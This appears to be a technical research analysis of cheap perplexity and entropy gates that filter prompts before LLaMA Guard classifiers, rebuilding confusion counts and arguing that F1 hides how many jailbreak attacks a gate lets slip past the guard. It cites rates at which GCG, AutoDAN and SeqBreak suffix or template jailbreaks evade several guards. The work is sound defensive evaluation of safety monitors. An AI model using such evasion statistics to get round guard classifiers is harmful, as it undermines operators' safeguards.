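| Attack, not flagged (FN) | 109 | 130 |
| Benign, flagged (FP) | 184 | 139 |
| Benign, not flagged (TN) | 16,389 | 16,434 |
| Guard calls | 17,297 | 9,996 |

F1 is then 1,230/1,523 = 0.808 for the guard alone and 1,188/1,457 = 0.815 for the hybrid. Both match the published scores.

These counts are approximate because the scores have only two decimals. A recall of 0.85 could be anything from 0.845 to 0.855, which allows 612 to 619 attacks. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, describe how to find the exact range: list every possible pair of whole-number counts, and keep the pairs that reproduce all the published scores after rounding. They apply tests from an earlier work, *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary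 Classification Problems* (2023). For this stream, the precision, recall and F1 in each row leave these possibilities:

| System | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1 alone | 612–619 | 178–190 |
| with CPD | 591–597 | 135–144 |
| with windowed perplexity | 599–604 | 165–172 |
| with global perplexity | 607–611 | 177–183 |
| LLaMA Guard 2 alone | 482–488 | 110–118 |
| with CPD | 474 | 108–109 |
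| with windowed perplexity | 475–481 | 108–116 |
| with global perplexity | 478–481 | 116–121 |

Every row has at least one pair of counts that fits, so the published scores are consistent.

### A small gain with one guard and a small loss with the other

With CPD in front of LLaMA Guard 1, the hybrid missed between 15 and 28 of the attacks that the guard alone caught, and raised between 34 and 55 fewer false alarms. Retained recall was between 95.5% and 97.5%. The guard alone had an F1 of at most 0.813 and the hybrid had at least 0.815, so F1 rose on this stream by between 0.002 and 0.015.

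Adding the gate to LLaMA Guard 2 lowered F1. The hybrid must have caught 474 attacks, because with 475 its recall would round to 0.66, and with 473 its F1 would round to 0.72. The guard alone caught 482 to 488, so the gate lost 8 to 14 of them.

The global perplexity row narrows the range for the number of false alarms. That hybrid raised at least 116, and a hybrid can't raise more than its guard does alone, so LLaMA Guard 2 alone raised 116 to 118. CPD therefore removed only 7 to 10 of them. F1 fell from between 0.729 and 0.735 to between 0.725 and 0.726. Both round to 0.73, so the small loss doesn't show at two decimals.

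The windowed perplexity gate changed the guard's results less because it skipped fewer prompts. In front of LLaMA Guard 1, it lost 8 to 20 attacks and removed 6 to 25 false alarms. Global perplexity was useless as a gate because it skipped only eight prompts in front of LLaMA Guard 1, and at least one of them was an attack that the guard would have caught.

### Most benign prompts still reached the guard

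A perfect gate would have saved 95.8% of the calls. CPD saved 42.2%, less than half of that.

The published figures don't include the number of attacks that CPD skipped, but the rebuilt counts put it between 15 and 133. The lower bound is the smallest possible loss with LLaMA Guard 1, and the upper bound is the largest number of attacks that the hybrid could have missed in total. The other 7,168 to 7,286 skipped prompts were benign. CPD therefore escalated 56% to 57% of the benign prompts, and about 93% of the remaining guard calls still went to benign prompts.

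For LLaMA Guard 2, Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose a lower threshold, at which CPD escalated about 65% of benign prompts. Windowed perplexity, used as the gate for LLaMA Guard 1, escalated 81% to 82% of benign prompts.

With a higher threshold, CPD could have skipped many more benign prompts, but it would have missed more attacks. In the smaller experiment, at the threshold with the best stand-alone F1, it flagged 84% of attacks and 18% of benign prompts with similarly high perplexity. At those rates, it would save about 79% of the guard calls on this stream, but 16% of the attacks would never reach the guard. Keeping about 97% of LLaMA Guard 1's detections required a threshold low enough to escalate three times as many benign prompts.

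### Why there are two headline savings

The abstract reports savings of 17–22%, while Alshaalan and Rodrigues's ICML 2026 poster reports 33.8–42.2%. Both ranges come from the same gate, guards and prompts, but at different thresholds.

The lower figures are for the threshold with the highest hybrid F1, where CPD saved 22.3% of calls to LLaMA Guard 1 and 16.7% of calls to LLaMA Guard 2. The higher figures come from rounding every F1 to two decimals, keeping all thresholds that tied for the highest rounded score, and choosing the one that saved the most calls.

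Suppose four thresholds save 22%, 35%, 42% and 43% of calls, with F1 scores of 0.819, 0.817, 0.815 and 0.814 (invented numbers). The first rule picks the threshold that saves 22%. The second picks the one that saves 42%, because 0.814 rounds down to 0.81.

It makes sense to give up a little F1 for nearly twice the savings, but under the second rule, the allowed loss depends on rounding. If the highest F1 is 0.824, the rule allows a drop of 0.009, but if it is 0.816, the rule allows only 0.001. With LLaMA Guard 1, a drop of 0.01 means about 12 more missed attacks if false alarms stay the same. The rule also tends to select a threshold whose F1 is barely high enough to round up. The hybrid with LLaMA Guard 2, for example, has an F1 between 0.725 and 0.726, and anything below 0.725 would round to 0.72.

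The rule didn't favor CPD in the comparison with LLaMA Guard 1. CPD had to keep an F1 that rounds to 0.82, while windowed perplexity, whose F1 never exceeded 0.81, only had to keep 0.81. If CPD had also been allowed to fall to 0.81, it would probably have saved more than 42.2% of guard calls.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues call the 42.2% and 33.8% figures the more useful summary in practice. They don't publish precision and recall at the thresholds with the highest F1, so an operator can't tell how many of the lost attacks the more cautious setting would recover.

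### A threshold chosen and scored on the same prompts

For the gating test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe sweeping thresholds on the 17,297-prompt stream. They mention no held-out part, as they do for the balanced test. They appear to have chosen both the gate threshold and the block length for windowed perplexity on the same prompts they used to score the gate.

For CPD, the number of calls saved should change little on new prompts of the same kind, because it is based on thousands of skipped prompts. The share of attacks lost is less certain. If the gate lost 21 of 615 caught attacks, the true loss could be anywhere from about 2% to 5% because of random variation alone, even with a threshold fixed in advance. A threshold chosen because its F1 just reaches 0.725 could also easily produce a rounded F1 of 0.72 on the next stream.

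### Benign prompts made harder for perplexity

Alshaalan and Rodrigues multiplied the perplexities of the smoother attacks by three and sampled benign prompts to match, so the benign prompts aren't a random sample of what people ask. For an attack with a perplexity of 40, for example, the target for a benign prompt is 120.

This puts any gate based on perplexity at a disadvantage. Benign prompts tend to have the high scores, so the gate would have to skip many attacks before reaching the benign ones. That explains why global perplexity could skip only eight prompts before its F1 began to fall.

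Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose this sampling because harmless text, such as technical documentation, specialist jargon and questions in many languages, can also have high perplexity. Earlier work had often found higher perplexity in attacks than in benign prompts, and they wanted to test the gates where that pattern is reversed.

The paper's smaller experiment shows how much the sampling matters. Each run used the same 724 attacks and 765 to 790 benign prompts, and compared CPD with windowed perplexity in blocks of 15 tokens. The last two columns give the share of benign prompts that each detector flagged at its best stand-alone threshold.

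| Perplexity of benign prompts, relative to the smoother attacks | AUROC, CPD | AUROC, windowed perplexity | Benign flagged, CPD | Benign flagged, windowed perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 0.81 | 29% | 37% |
| Twice as high | 0.89 | 0.73 | 20% | 49% |
| Three times as high | 0.90 | 0.67 | 18% | 99% |

When the perplexities were equal, CPD was only slightly better. Most of its lead at the higher levels came from windowed perplexity getting worse, though CPD also improved. The sampling may therefore have raised CPD's savings as well as lowered its rivals'. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that benign prompts keep a steady entropy even when their perplexity is high, which makes the shift at the start of a suffix easier to detect.

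The comparison of 42.2% with 18.2% applies to a service whose benign prompts are less predictable to the model than the attacks are. A translation tool or a specialist forum might be like that. For a chatbot that mostly gets everyday questions in English, the gap could be much smaller. The poster accurately calls the data a "stress stream". In their lay summary, Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the lower savings as coming from "realistic traffic", which fits the share of unsafe prompts better than it fits the benign text.

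### Where the 4.2% comes from

Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the share of attacks to resemble the 3% to 10% of inputs that are toxic or unsafe in logs of real conversations. Their source is *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million conversations with a free, anonymous chatbot. Two automatic detectors agreed in flagging 3.73% of its user messages, and at least one of them flagged 10.46%. The chatbot's anonymity may have attracted more toxic users than other services have. The *ShareChat* collection (2025) reports a rate of 2.9%, compared with 6.05% for *WildChat* with the same detector.

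So 4.2% is plausible for toxic messages in general, but few of these resemble the attacks in the stream. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's detector found in *WildChat*. Many of the jailbreak prompts were exact copies of text that circulates online for people to paste in front of a request. The share of real prompts with an optimized suffix is probably far below 4.2%.

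With almost no attacks in the stream, CPD at the same threshold would save 43% to 44% of calls, only slightly more than the current 42.2%. A bigger problem is that the stream has no toxic messages in plain words. If CPD escalated about 56% of such messages, as it did with benign prompts in front of LLaMA Guard 1, the hybrid would miss over 40% of those that the guard alone would flag. The F1 of 0.82 would not reflect these misses.

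### Other guards and other attacks

CPD helps F1 with one of the two guards but not the other, so the result for a third is hard to predict. A gate can hurt a stronger guard's results more. If the guard recognized every attack, the hybrid's recall would equal CPD's, which is between 82% and 98% according to the rebuilt counts.

Guards that strong exist for suffix attacks. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of defenses against jailbreaks, measured the share of attacks that each guard let through, using 100 harmful requests for each attack program:

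| Guard or filter | GCG attacks let through | AutoDAN attacks let through |
|---|---|---|
| Global perplexity filter | 62% | 100% |
| LLaMA Guard 1 | 39% | 48% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 1% |

LLaMA Guard 1 did much worse here than on the stream, so the same guard's recall depends heavily on the requests and suffixes in the test. WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught nearly everything but had comparatively high false-positive rates on harmless prompts that look dangerous. A gate might remove some of those false alarms, and because GuardReasoner is slow, each skipped call would save more time. An operator would have to run CPD in front of one of these guards to find out whether these gains make up for the attacks the gate misses.

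The stream also doesn't test attacks without a suffix, which are often more successful on newer models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on 100 harmful goals. GCG suffixes succeeded on 15 of the goals with GPT-4o and 2 with Claude Sonnet 4, neither of which is a current model. SeqBreak, which disguises the request inside a template, succeeded on 98 and 60 respectively, though it was allowed more attempts.

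## Why gates with the same F1 can differ greatly

On the stream of 17,297 prompts, the entropy gate CPD and windowed perplexity both had a hybrid F1 of 0.73, but CPD saved about 3,500 more calls to LLaMA Guard 2. At about half a second per call, that is 30 minutes of processor time, which F1 does not measure.

Equal scores can also hide extra missed attacks, if fewer false alarms offset them.

### What a skipped prompt does to F1

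Skipping a prompt saves one guard call, but it changes the final result only if the guard would have flagged that prompt. This gives four cases. The last column shows roughly how many prompts fall into each when CPD runs before LLaMA Guard 1, using counts rebuilt from the published scores.

| Skipped prompt | Change in the counts | F1 | Effect apart from the saved call | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
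| Benign, guard would have cleared it | None (true negative) | Unchanged | None | 7,126–7,235 |
| Benign, guard would have flagged it | False positive becomes true negative | Rises | One fewer false alarm | 45 |
| Attack, guard would have caught it | True positive becomes false negative | Falls | One more missed attack | 21 |
| Attack, guard would have missed it | None (false negative) | Unchanged | None | 0–109 |

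Only 66 of the 7,301 skipped prompts, less than 1%, affected F1. The other 7,235 account for nearly all the savings.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with F1 in a slightly different form. The denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, equals the number of flagged prompts plus the number of attacks, so

F1 = 2TP / (flagged prompts + attacks)

LLaMA Guard 1 alone has an F1 of 1,230/1,523, or 0.8076. If a gate skips a benign prompt that the guard would have flagged, F1 rises to 1,230/1,522, or 0.8081. If it skips an attack that the guard would have caught, F1 falls to 1,228/1,522, or 0.8068. Skipping a benign prompt that the guard would have cleared doesn't change the fraction, so a gate could skip 7,000 of them and F1 would still be 0.8076.

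### Why counting true negatives doesn't help

Alshaalan and Rodrigues explain that gates with equal F1 can save different numbers of guard calls because F1 leaves out true negatives, which are what a gate skips. Adding true negatives to the score would not solve the problem, because a benign prompt counts as a true negative whether the gate skips it or the guard reads and clears it.

Accuracy, the share of all prompts with a correct final result, includes true negatives. So does the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the final results follow the true labels. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0 on average for random flagging:

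MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

| Score | LLaMA Guard 1 alone | With the CPD gate |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.984 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Calls saved | 0% | 42.2% |

The small gains in accuracy and the Matthews correlation come from the same 66 prompts that moved F1. The number of guard calls saved doesn't affect any of these scores. A gate that skipped only those 66 prompts and sent the other 17,231 to the guard would save 0.4% of the calls, while one that skipped everything except the 733 prompts that the hybrid flags would save 95.8%. Both would produce the same four counts as CPD, so every score based on those counts would be identical for all three gates.

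The stream has 16,573 benign prompts, so the number of true negatives is always 16,573 minus the number of false alarms and adds no new information. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) points out that only two of the four counts can vary independently once the test set is fixed.

On mostly benign traffic, the Matthews correlation also behaves much like F1. When true negatives far outnumber everything else, they nearly cancel out of the formula, leaving the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, so the two scores rarely differ by much.

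Savings therefore need their own measure. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) likewise compares about two dozen scores based on the four counts and sets aside classification speed as a different kind of criterion.

Researchers who link records about the same person across databases have long had a similar problem. Comparing every record in one database with every record in another takes too much computation, so they first sort records into blocks, for example by postcode, and compare only those in the same block. They treat every pair they don't compare as a non-match, just as a hybrid treats every skipped prompt as benign.

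Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, tested data linkage methods on two extracts from North Carolina's voter register, each with about 224,000 records. The extracts contain about 50 billion possible pairs, and blocking left 3.5 million to compare. Nobody could infer that reduction from an F1 score. Hand and Christen treat link quality and the ability to handle large databases as separate aspects of a method, and their paper covers only quality.

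### How many attacks F1 lets a gate lose

F1 does reflect the trade between lost attacks and avoided false alarms, but at an exchange rate that few operators would choose. Let D be the number of flagged prompts plus the number of attacks for the guard alone. Suppose adding a gate removes r flags, and a of them were on real attacks. The new score is

F1 = 2(TP − a) / (D − r)

This is higher than the old score, 2TP/D, when

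a/r < TP/D

The right-hand side is half of the guard's own F1, so a gate raises F1 if attacks make up less than that share of the prompts that are no longer flagged. This is equivalent to the earlier condition that the gate removes more than 2/F1 − 1 false alarms for each lost detection.

For LLaMA Guard 1, half of F1 is 40%. Attacks made up a smaller share of the flags that CPD removed, 32% (21 of 66), so F1 rose. For LLaMA Guard 2, half of F1 is about 37%. Attacks made up a larger share of the removed flags, at least 44%, so F1 fell.

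Under this rule, an operator can raise LLaMA Guard 1's F1 by discarding 100 of its flags, even if 39 of them are on real attacks. In the extreme case, a gate could remove all 184 false alarms and lose about 124 of the 615 caught attacks, or a fifth of them, without lowering F1.

Lipton and colleagues proved a closely related result for a single classifier. If its scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. For example, a classifier with a maximum F1 of 0.8 reaches it by flagging everything with a probability above 40%. The best threshold can never be above 50%. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the result more briefly by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

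The threshold that maximizes F1 depends on how well the classifier does on the whole batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of being positive. If every other item in the batch is less likely to be positive, flagging this one raises the expected F1. If the batch contains many other items at 50%, the best expected F1 is about two-thirds and the threshold rises to one-third, so the same item goes unflagged.

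A threshold based on the harm of each error doesn't move in this way. With the invented losses from earlier, a stand-alone detector's threshold stays at about 1%. If the detector can reach an F1 of 0.8, maximizing F1 would set the threshold at 40%, and the detector would let through a prompt with a one-in-three chance of being an attack.

Lipton and colleagues also proved that a classifier with no information gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything. This explains why global perplexity did no better than flagging everything on the balanced test, and why windowed perplexity, tuned for F1, flagged 99% of the hardest benign prompts.

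### A gate that saves twice as much and misses more attacks

Consider a hypothetical gate with the rates that CPD had at its best stand-alone threshold, firing on 84% of attacks and 18% of benign prompts. Assume that the gate's errors are independent of the guard's, so that it skips 16% of the attacks LLaMA Guard 1 would catch and 82% of its false alarms. On the same stream of 17,297 prompts, the results would be:

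| Measure | Guard-only | CPD as tested | Hypothetical gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls saved | 0% | 42.2% | 79.2% |
| Attacks caught | 615 | 594 | 517 |
| False alarms | 184 | 139 | 33 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The hypothetical gate loses about 98 of the guard's 615 catches, but F1 stays at 0.81 because attacks make up 39% of the flags it removes, just under the 40% limit. Accuracy is highest for this system because accuracy counts a missed attack and a false alarm equally, and the gate avoids more false alarms (151) than it loses catches.

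The real CPD would probably do worse than this at the same threshold, because its errors aren't independent of the guard's. In the published test it skipped about 43% to 44% of benign prompts but removed only about a quarter of the false alarms. The benign prompts the guard wrongly flags seem to get higher entropy scores than other benign prompts, so a gate has to skip many prompts before it removes many false alarms. The example shows how much gates with the same F1 can differ, but it doesn't predict how a gate will perform.

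A very bad gate does lower F1 substantially. If a gate skipped 42.2% of prompts at random, the hybrid would lose detected attacks and false alarms in equal proportion, and F1 would fall from 0.81 to 0.60. So an F1 close to the guard's own is evidence that the gate can tell some attacks from benign prompts, but only weak evidence about how many attacks the system still catches.

Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, give an example with a much wider gap. Two classifiers sort 1,000 objects, 300 of them positive. The first finds 195 of the positives and raises 12 false alarms, while the second finds 280 and raises 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769. If the objects were prompts and the positives were attacks, the first would miss 105 attacks and the second would miss 20.

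### How prevalence changes which system comes out ahead

The share of attacks in the test can determine whether adding the gate raises or lowers F1. LLaMA Guard 1 alone has a recall of 84.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.11%. Adding CPD lowers these to 82.0% and 0.84%. The next table keeps those rates fixed and changes only the share of attacks. The last two columns apply the F1/2 rule.

| Prevalence | F1, guard-only | F1, hybrid | Attacks among the removed flags | Half of guard-only F1 |
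|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 91% | 46% |
| 4.2% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 32% | 40% |
| 1% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 10% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1% | 7% |

The guard alone has the higher F1 on the test set that is half attacks, and the hybrid does on the other three. Their F1 scores are equal at a prevalence of about 6.4%. At every prevalence, though, the gate loses 3.4% of the attacks the guard would catch and removes 24% of its false alarms. In a million prompts, that means 14,500 more missed attacks and about 1,400 fewer false alarms at 50% prevalence, but 29 more missed attacks and 2,700 fewer false alarms at 0.1%.

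In this hybrid, the gate slightly lowers the guard's F1 on a balanced benchmark but raises it on mostly benign traffic, so researchers testing on different data could reach opposite conclusions about whether the gate helps. The calculation assumes that the detection rates stay the same, which is unlikely if the benign prompts or the kinds of attack change along with the prevalence.

The right decision can also change with prevalence, though not necessarily at the same point. With the earlier losses of 1 for a guard call, 100 for refusing a harmless prompt and 10,000 for missing an attack, the gate is worth using if 0.1% of a million prompts are attacks. The extra missed attacks add 290,000 to the loss, but the avoided false alarms and saved calls reduce it by about 710,000. At 4.2%, the gate is a bad choice even though it raises F1, because the extra missed attacks add about 12 million and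 the gains are still only about 0.7 million.

An F1 score also means little without the prevalence. *Common Problems With the Usage of F-Measure and Accuracy Metrics* (Lavazza and Morasca, 2023) compares each score with that of a random classifier that flags items at a rate equal to the prevalence. On average, that classifier's F1 equals the prevalence. The guard's F1 of 0.91 on the half-attack set is therefore less than twice the random score. With the same detection rates, its F1 falls to 0.13 at a prevalence of 0.1%, but this is about 130 times the random score.

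### The case against F1

Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for years about whether F1 is a sound way to compare classifiers. Most of the objections concern classification in general, and some matter more for gates than others do.

The oldest complaint about F1 is that it ignores true negatives. Lavazza and Morasca show two test results that each have 50 true positives, 40 false positives and 10 false negatives. Both have an F1 of 0.67, although one has 30 true negatives and the other has 100. This is a good reason not to compare F1 scores from different test sets. Two gates tested on the same prompts can't differ in this way, because each extra true negative means one fewer false positive.

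Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, considers the reply that F1 reflects true negatives indirectly when the totals are fixed. He objects that this fails when there are no true positives, because F1 is then zero whatever the other counts are. The objection is correct but matters little in practice here, because an operator would reject a system that catches no attacks anyway.

Powers's stronger argument is that F1 can be higher for a program that guesses than for one that judges each case. The English word "water" is a noun about 90% of the time. A program that always labels it a noun has a recall of 100% and a precision of 90% for nouns, so its F1 is about 0.95. Powers reports that developers of language software raised their scores by guessing this way, and that a better system could score lower. Guessing scores well here because most uses of the word are nouns. On traffic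 with one attack per thousand prompts, flagging everything gives an F1 of only 0.002, so the objection applies much more to balanced benchmarks than to live traffic.

Hand and Christen object to the way F1 combines precision and recall. They show that it equals a weighted average of the two, in which recall has the weight

attacks / (attacks + flagged prompts)

The weight on recall depends on how many prompts the system flags. It is 48% for LLaMA Guard 1 alone, 50% with CPD and 57% with the hypothetical gate. They argue that the importance of recall should depend on the problem and the user, not on the system under test, and that F1 compares systems fairly only when they flag the same number of items.

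Under the F1/2 rule, about 1.5 false alarms offset one lost attack for a guard with an F1 of 0.8, and about 14 do for a guard with an F1 of 0.13, although the harm from an attack is the same. A defender of F1 could object that the harmonic mean applies one formula to every system and that the changing weights appear only when it is rewritten as an arithmetic mean, but the F1/2 rule raises the same worry without that rewriting. Hand and Christen's remedy, adjusting thresholds until each system flags equally many items, is also hard to apply here because LLaMA Guard had no adjustable threshold in the test.

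Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and F1 can overstate performance on imbalanced data. They prefer the Matthews correlation because it is high only if a classifier does well on all four cells of the confusion matrix. Lavazza and Morasca cite a finding that using this coefficient instead of F1 would reverse about 22% of the results in 38 software-engineering studies. For the three systems above, however, the choice of metric makes almost no difference. The hypothetical gate has the highest Matthews correlation of the three, 0.813, even though it misses 29% of all attacks.

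### The case for F1 when attacks are rare

The main argument for F1 is that accuracy, the obvious alternative, is much worse when attacks are rare. Christen and colleagues note that a huge number of correct results on the uninteresting class, here benign prompts, can swamp an error rate. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but has an F1 of zero. LLaMA Guard 1 is only 98.9% accurate because of its false alarms, so an operator who judged by accuracy would switch it off.

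Even critics of F1 accept it under some conditions. Powers concedes that it is "not unreasonable" if only one class is of interest. Christen and colleagues recommend it only where the negative class doesn't matter for the problem, and then only alongside precision and recall. Cancer screening is their example of a problem where the negative class does matter, because being correctly cleared matters a great deal to healthy patients. A guard that blocks what it flags is similar, since a false alarm means refusing a harmless request, although F1 does count that refusal through precision.

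For security work, Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, in *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?*, defend the use of precision, which shows directly what share of an analyst's alerts are worth reading, but attack the equal weighting of the two errors. A missed ransomware infection may do thousands of times as much damage as a false alarm, and for a port scan the two costs may be similar. Their cost score therefore adds a ratio, c, for how many false alarms one missed attack is worth. On a fixed test set, it ranks systems by

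FP + c × FN

A lower score is better. On five security datasets, choosing thresholds by this score instead of F1 reduced the cost of errors by 49% on average when the two kinds of error had different costs.

Applied to the three systems on the LLaMA Guard stream, the cost score separates what F1 left nearly tied:

| One missed attack is as bad as | Guard-only | CPD as tested | Hypothetical gate | Lowest error cost |
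|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 293 | 269 | 240 | Hypothetical gate |
| 2 false alarms | 402 | 399 | 448 | CPD |
| 10 false alarms | 1,274 | 1,439 | 2,107 | Guard-only |

If a missed attack is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a false alarm, the guard alone has the lowest weighted error. Most operators would set the ratio well above that, so for them both gates make the final results worse, and the only reason to use one is to save guard calls.

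Like F1, the cost score leaves out those calls. Hand, Christen and Ziyad describe a measure from card-fraud detection that adds the cost of investigating every flagged transaction, genuine or not, to the cost of missed frauds. In a hybrid, the guard call corresponds to the investigation, so a similar sum can measure saved calls and lost attacks in the same unit.

The hypothetical gate saves about 6,400 more guard calls than CPD as tested but misses 77 more attacks. For each additional missed attack, it saves about 83 guard calls and avoids about 1.4 false alarms. LLaMA Guard 1 takes 0.55 seconds per prompt on one H100, so 83 calls take about 46 seconds. An operator who compared only the F1 scores, 0.82 for CPD and 0.81 for the hypothetical gate, wouldn't see this tradeoff.

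## Comparing gates on equal terms

To rank gates fairly, an operator puts each one in front of the same guard, on the same prompts, and compares the guard calls saved at the same loss of recall. The guard has to run only once per prompt:

1. Run the guard on every test prompt and store its verdicts.
2. Run each gate on the same prompts and store its scores.
3. Move each gate's threshold from the lowest score to the highest. At every step, use the stored verdicts to work out the calls saved and the retained recall.
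4. Plot retained recall against calls saved, with one curve per gate.
5. Read off the calls saved at a loss of recall chosen before the test, and note the hybrid's false-positive rate at that point.

As with a single gate, the thresholds should come from one sample and the reported figures from another.

### The curve and its two reference points

The curve starts at guard-only, with no calls saved and a retained recall of 100%. The other reference is a gate that skips prompts at random. If it skips 30% of all prompts, it also skips about 30% of the attacks the guard would catch, so its retained recall falls in a straight line from 100% to zero. At 42.2% of calls saved, random skipping would leave LLaMA Guard 1 with a recall of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.60, while CPD kept both at 0.82.

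*WebOverlay* (2026) gives a full curve for a different task, finding pop-ups that cover web pages. An object detector acted as the gate for a more compute-intensive vision model on 2,364 pages, about 18% of which had a pop-up.

| Gate threshold | Calls saved | Pop-ups that pass the gate | Pop-ups that pass with random skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.1% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| 0.20 | 11.4% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
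| 0.25 | 25.3% | 86.4% | 74.7% |
| 0.30 | 37.4% | 79.0% | 62.6% |
| 0.40 | 53.3% | 69.0% | 46.7% |
| 0.50 | 63.6% | 60.2% | 36.4% |

The gate beats random skipping at every threshold, but saving half of the calls loses about a third of the pop-ups. The team recommends running the second model on every page. (The third column counts all pop-ups. Retained recall would count only those that the second model finds.)

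People who screen research papers for literature reviews use the same baseline. *Automation of Citation Screening for Systematic Literature Reviews using Neural Networks* (2022) describes their main measure, work saved over sampling. For a gate, it is

calls saved − (1 − retained recall)

The second term is what random skipping would save at the same recall. In front of LLaMA Guard 1, CPD scores 42.2 − 3.4 = 38.8 percentage points, and windowed perplexity scores about 16. Global perplexity scores slightly below zero, so it did worse than random skipping.

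This measure is useful only at a fixed recall, which reviewers usually set at 95%. In the pop-up test, it rises from 6 points at 95% recall to 24 points at 60%, where the gate misses 40% of the pop-ups. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (2025) also uses a normalized version, which for a gate is the share of benign prompts skipped at the chosen recall. Its advantage is that it does not depend on prevalence.

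### Fixing the loss or fixing the budget

The published results for LLaMA Guard 1 compare CPD and windowed perplexity at different levels of recall. CPD saved more calls but lost about 21 of the guard's detections, compared with about 14 for windowed perplexity. Recall could be roughly equalized by using CPD on a random two-thirds of prompts and sending the rest straight to the guard. That would lose about 14 detections and save 28% of the calls, compared with windowed perplexity's 18.2%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true saving could be anywhere from 16% to 38%. CPD is probably the better gate at equal recall, but the scores are too imprecise to prove it.

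Kotte compared four ways of routing queries from a small language model to a large one, all at an F1 of 0.91. Kotte's router used the equivalent of 2.08 small-model runs per query, the other three used 2.18 to 2.31, and using the large model for everything took 3.02. Kotte reports a 31% reduction relative to the large model alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 35%.

The saving is probably much smaller than that. The router uses the small model's output to route each query, yet the cost formula counts only the large model when a query is escalated. The published costs imply that about 53% of queries were escalated. Including the small model for those queries raises the cost to about 2.6 and cuts the saving to about 13%. The ranking doesn't change, because the same omission applies to all four routers. The confidence interval doesn't account for this error, since it covers only random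 variation between queries.

The other approach is to fix the share of benign traffic that a gate may escalate to the guard, then compare recall. Kisielewicz and colleagues did this for web attacks with JEV and Clef, a competing model from Cloudflare. The two looked equally good when 5% of benign requests could be escalated, since both escalated at least 97.6% of every type of attack. When the limit was 0.1%, JEV escalated 82% to 97%, depending on the type, and Clef 68% to 91%.

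The best gate can also depend on how much compute is allowed. In the 2025 experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, the single retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe was better when total compute had to stay below 5% of the large classifier's. Comparing gates at two or three compute limits, or publishing the whole curve of performance against compute, is therefore more useful than comparing them at one limit.

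### Putting prices on the errors

A gate that saves more calls but loses more attacks can be compared with another only by weighing calls against attacks. Adding CPD to LLaMA Guard 1 lowered recall by 0.03, or about 22 of the 724 attacks. (Subtracting the rebuilt counts gives 21, because each was rounded separately.) It also removed about 45 false alarms and 7,301 guard calls. Leaving out the gate's own cost, the gate pays for itself if

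22 × cost of a missed attack < 45 × cost of a false alarm + 7,301 × cost of a guard call

Dividing by 22 shows that a missed attack has to cost less than about two false alarms plus 332 guard calls. Those calls take about three minutes on an H100, or 15 cents at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Because the published scores are rounded, the number of calls could be anywhere from about 260 to 490.

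Windowed perplexity is better than no gate only if a missed attack is less bad than about one false alarm plus 224 guard calls. CPD is better than windowed perplexity whenever a missed attack is less bad than about four false alarms plus 594 guard calls, which is always true when the first condition holds. So at the published thresholds, and taking the rebuilt counts at face value, windowed perplexity is never the best choice.

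When weights apply to error rates instead of counts, how bad a missed attack is relative to a false alarm depends on how common attacks are. To choose thresholds, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* gives a weight of 5 to the share of attacks missed and 50 to the share of benign prompts flagged. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, there are 999 benign prompts for each attack, so these weights make one missed attack as bad as about 100 false alarms, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight. If 4.2% of prompts are attacks, one missed attack is as bad as about two false alarms.

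### When the cost of a missed attack is unknown

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how much harm a missed attack does. The main model may refuse the request anyway, or it may help someone do serious harm, so any average would be little more than a guess.

Often, though, an operator only needs to find the break-even price, where the decision changes, and ask whether the true cost could plausibly be on the other side. An operator who can't put a price on a missed attack may still be sure that it is worse than two false alarms and 15 cents of computing, and so should not put CPD in front of LLaMA Guard 1 on traffic like this stream. If the plausible range includes the break-even price, the report should give the result at both ends of the range.

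Setting a limit on lost recall implies a tradeoff between missed attacks and saved guard calls, even if operators never state it. At a prevalence of 4.2%, accepting CPD's loss of recall means missing one more attack for every 332 guard calls saved. With the same detection rates and a prevalence of 0.1%, it means missing one more for about every 15,000 calls saved. The same limit saves many more calls per missed attack when attacks are rare, so operators should review it if prevalence changes.

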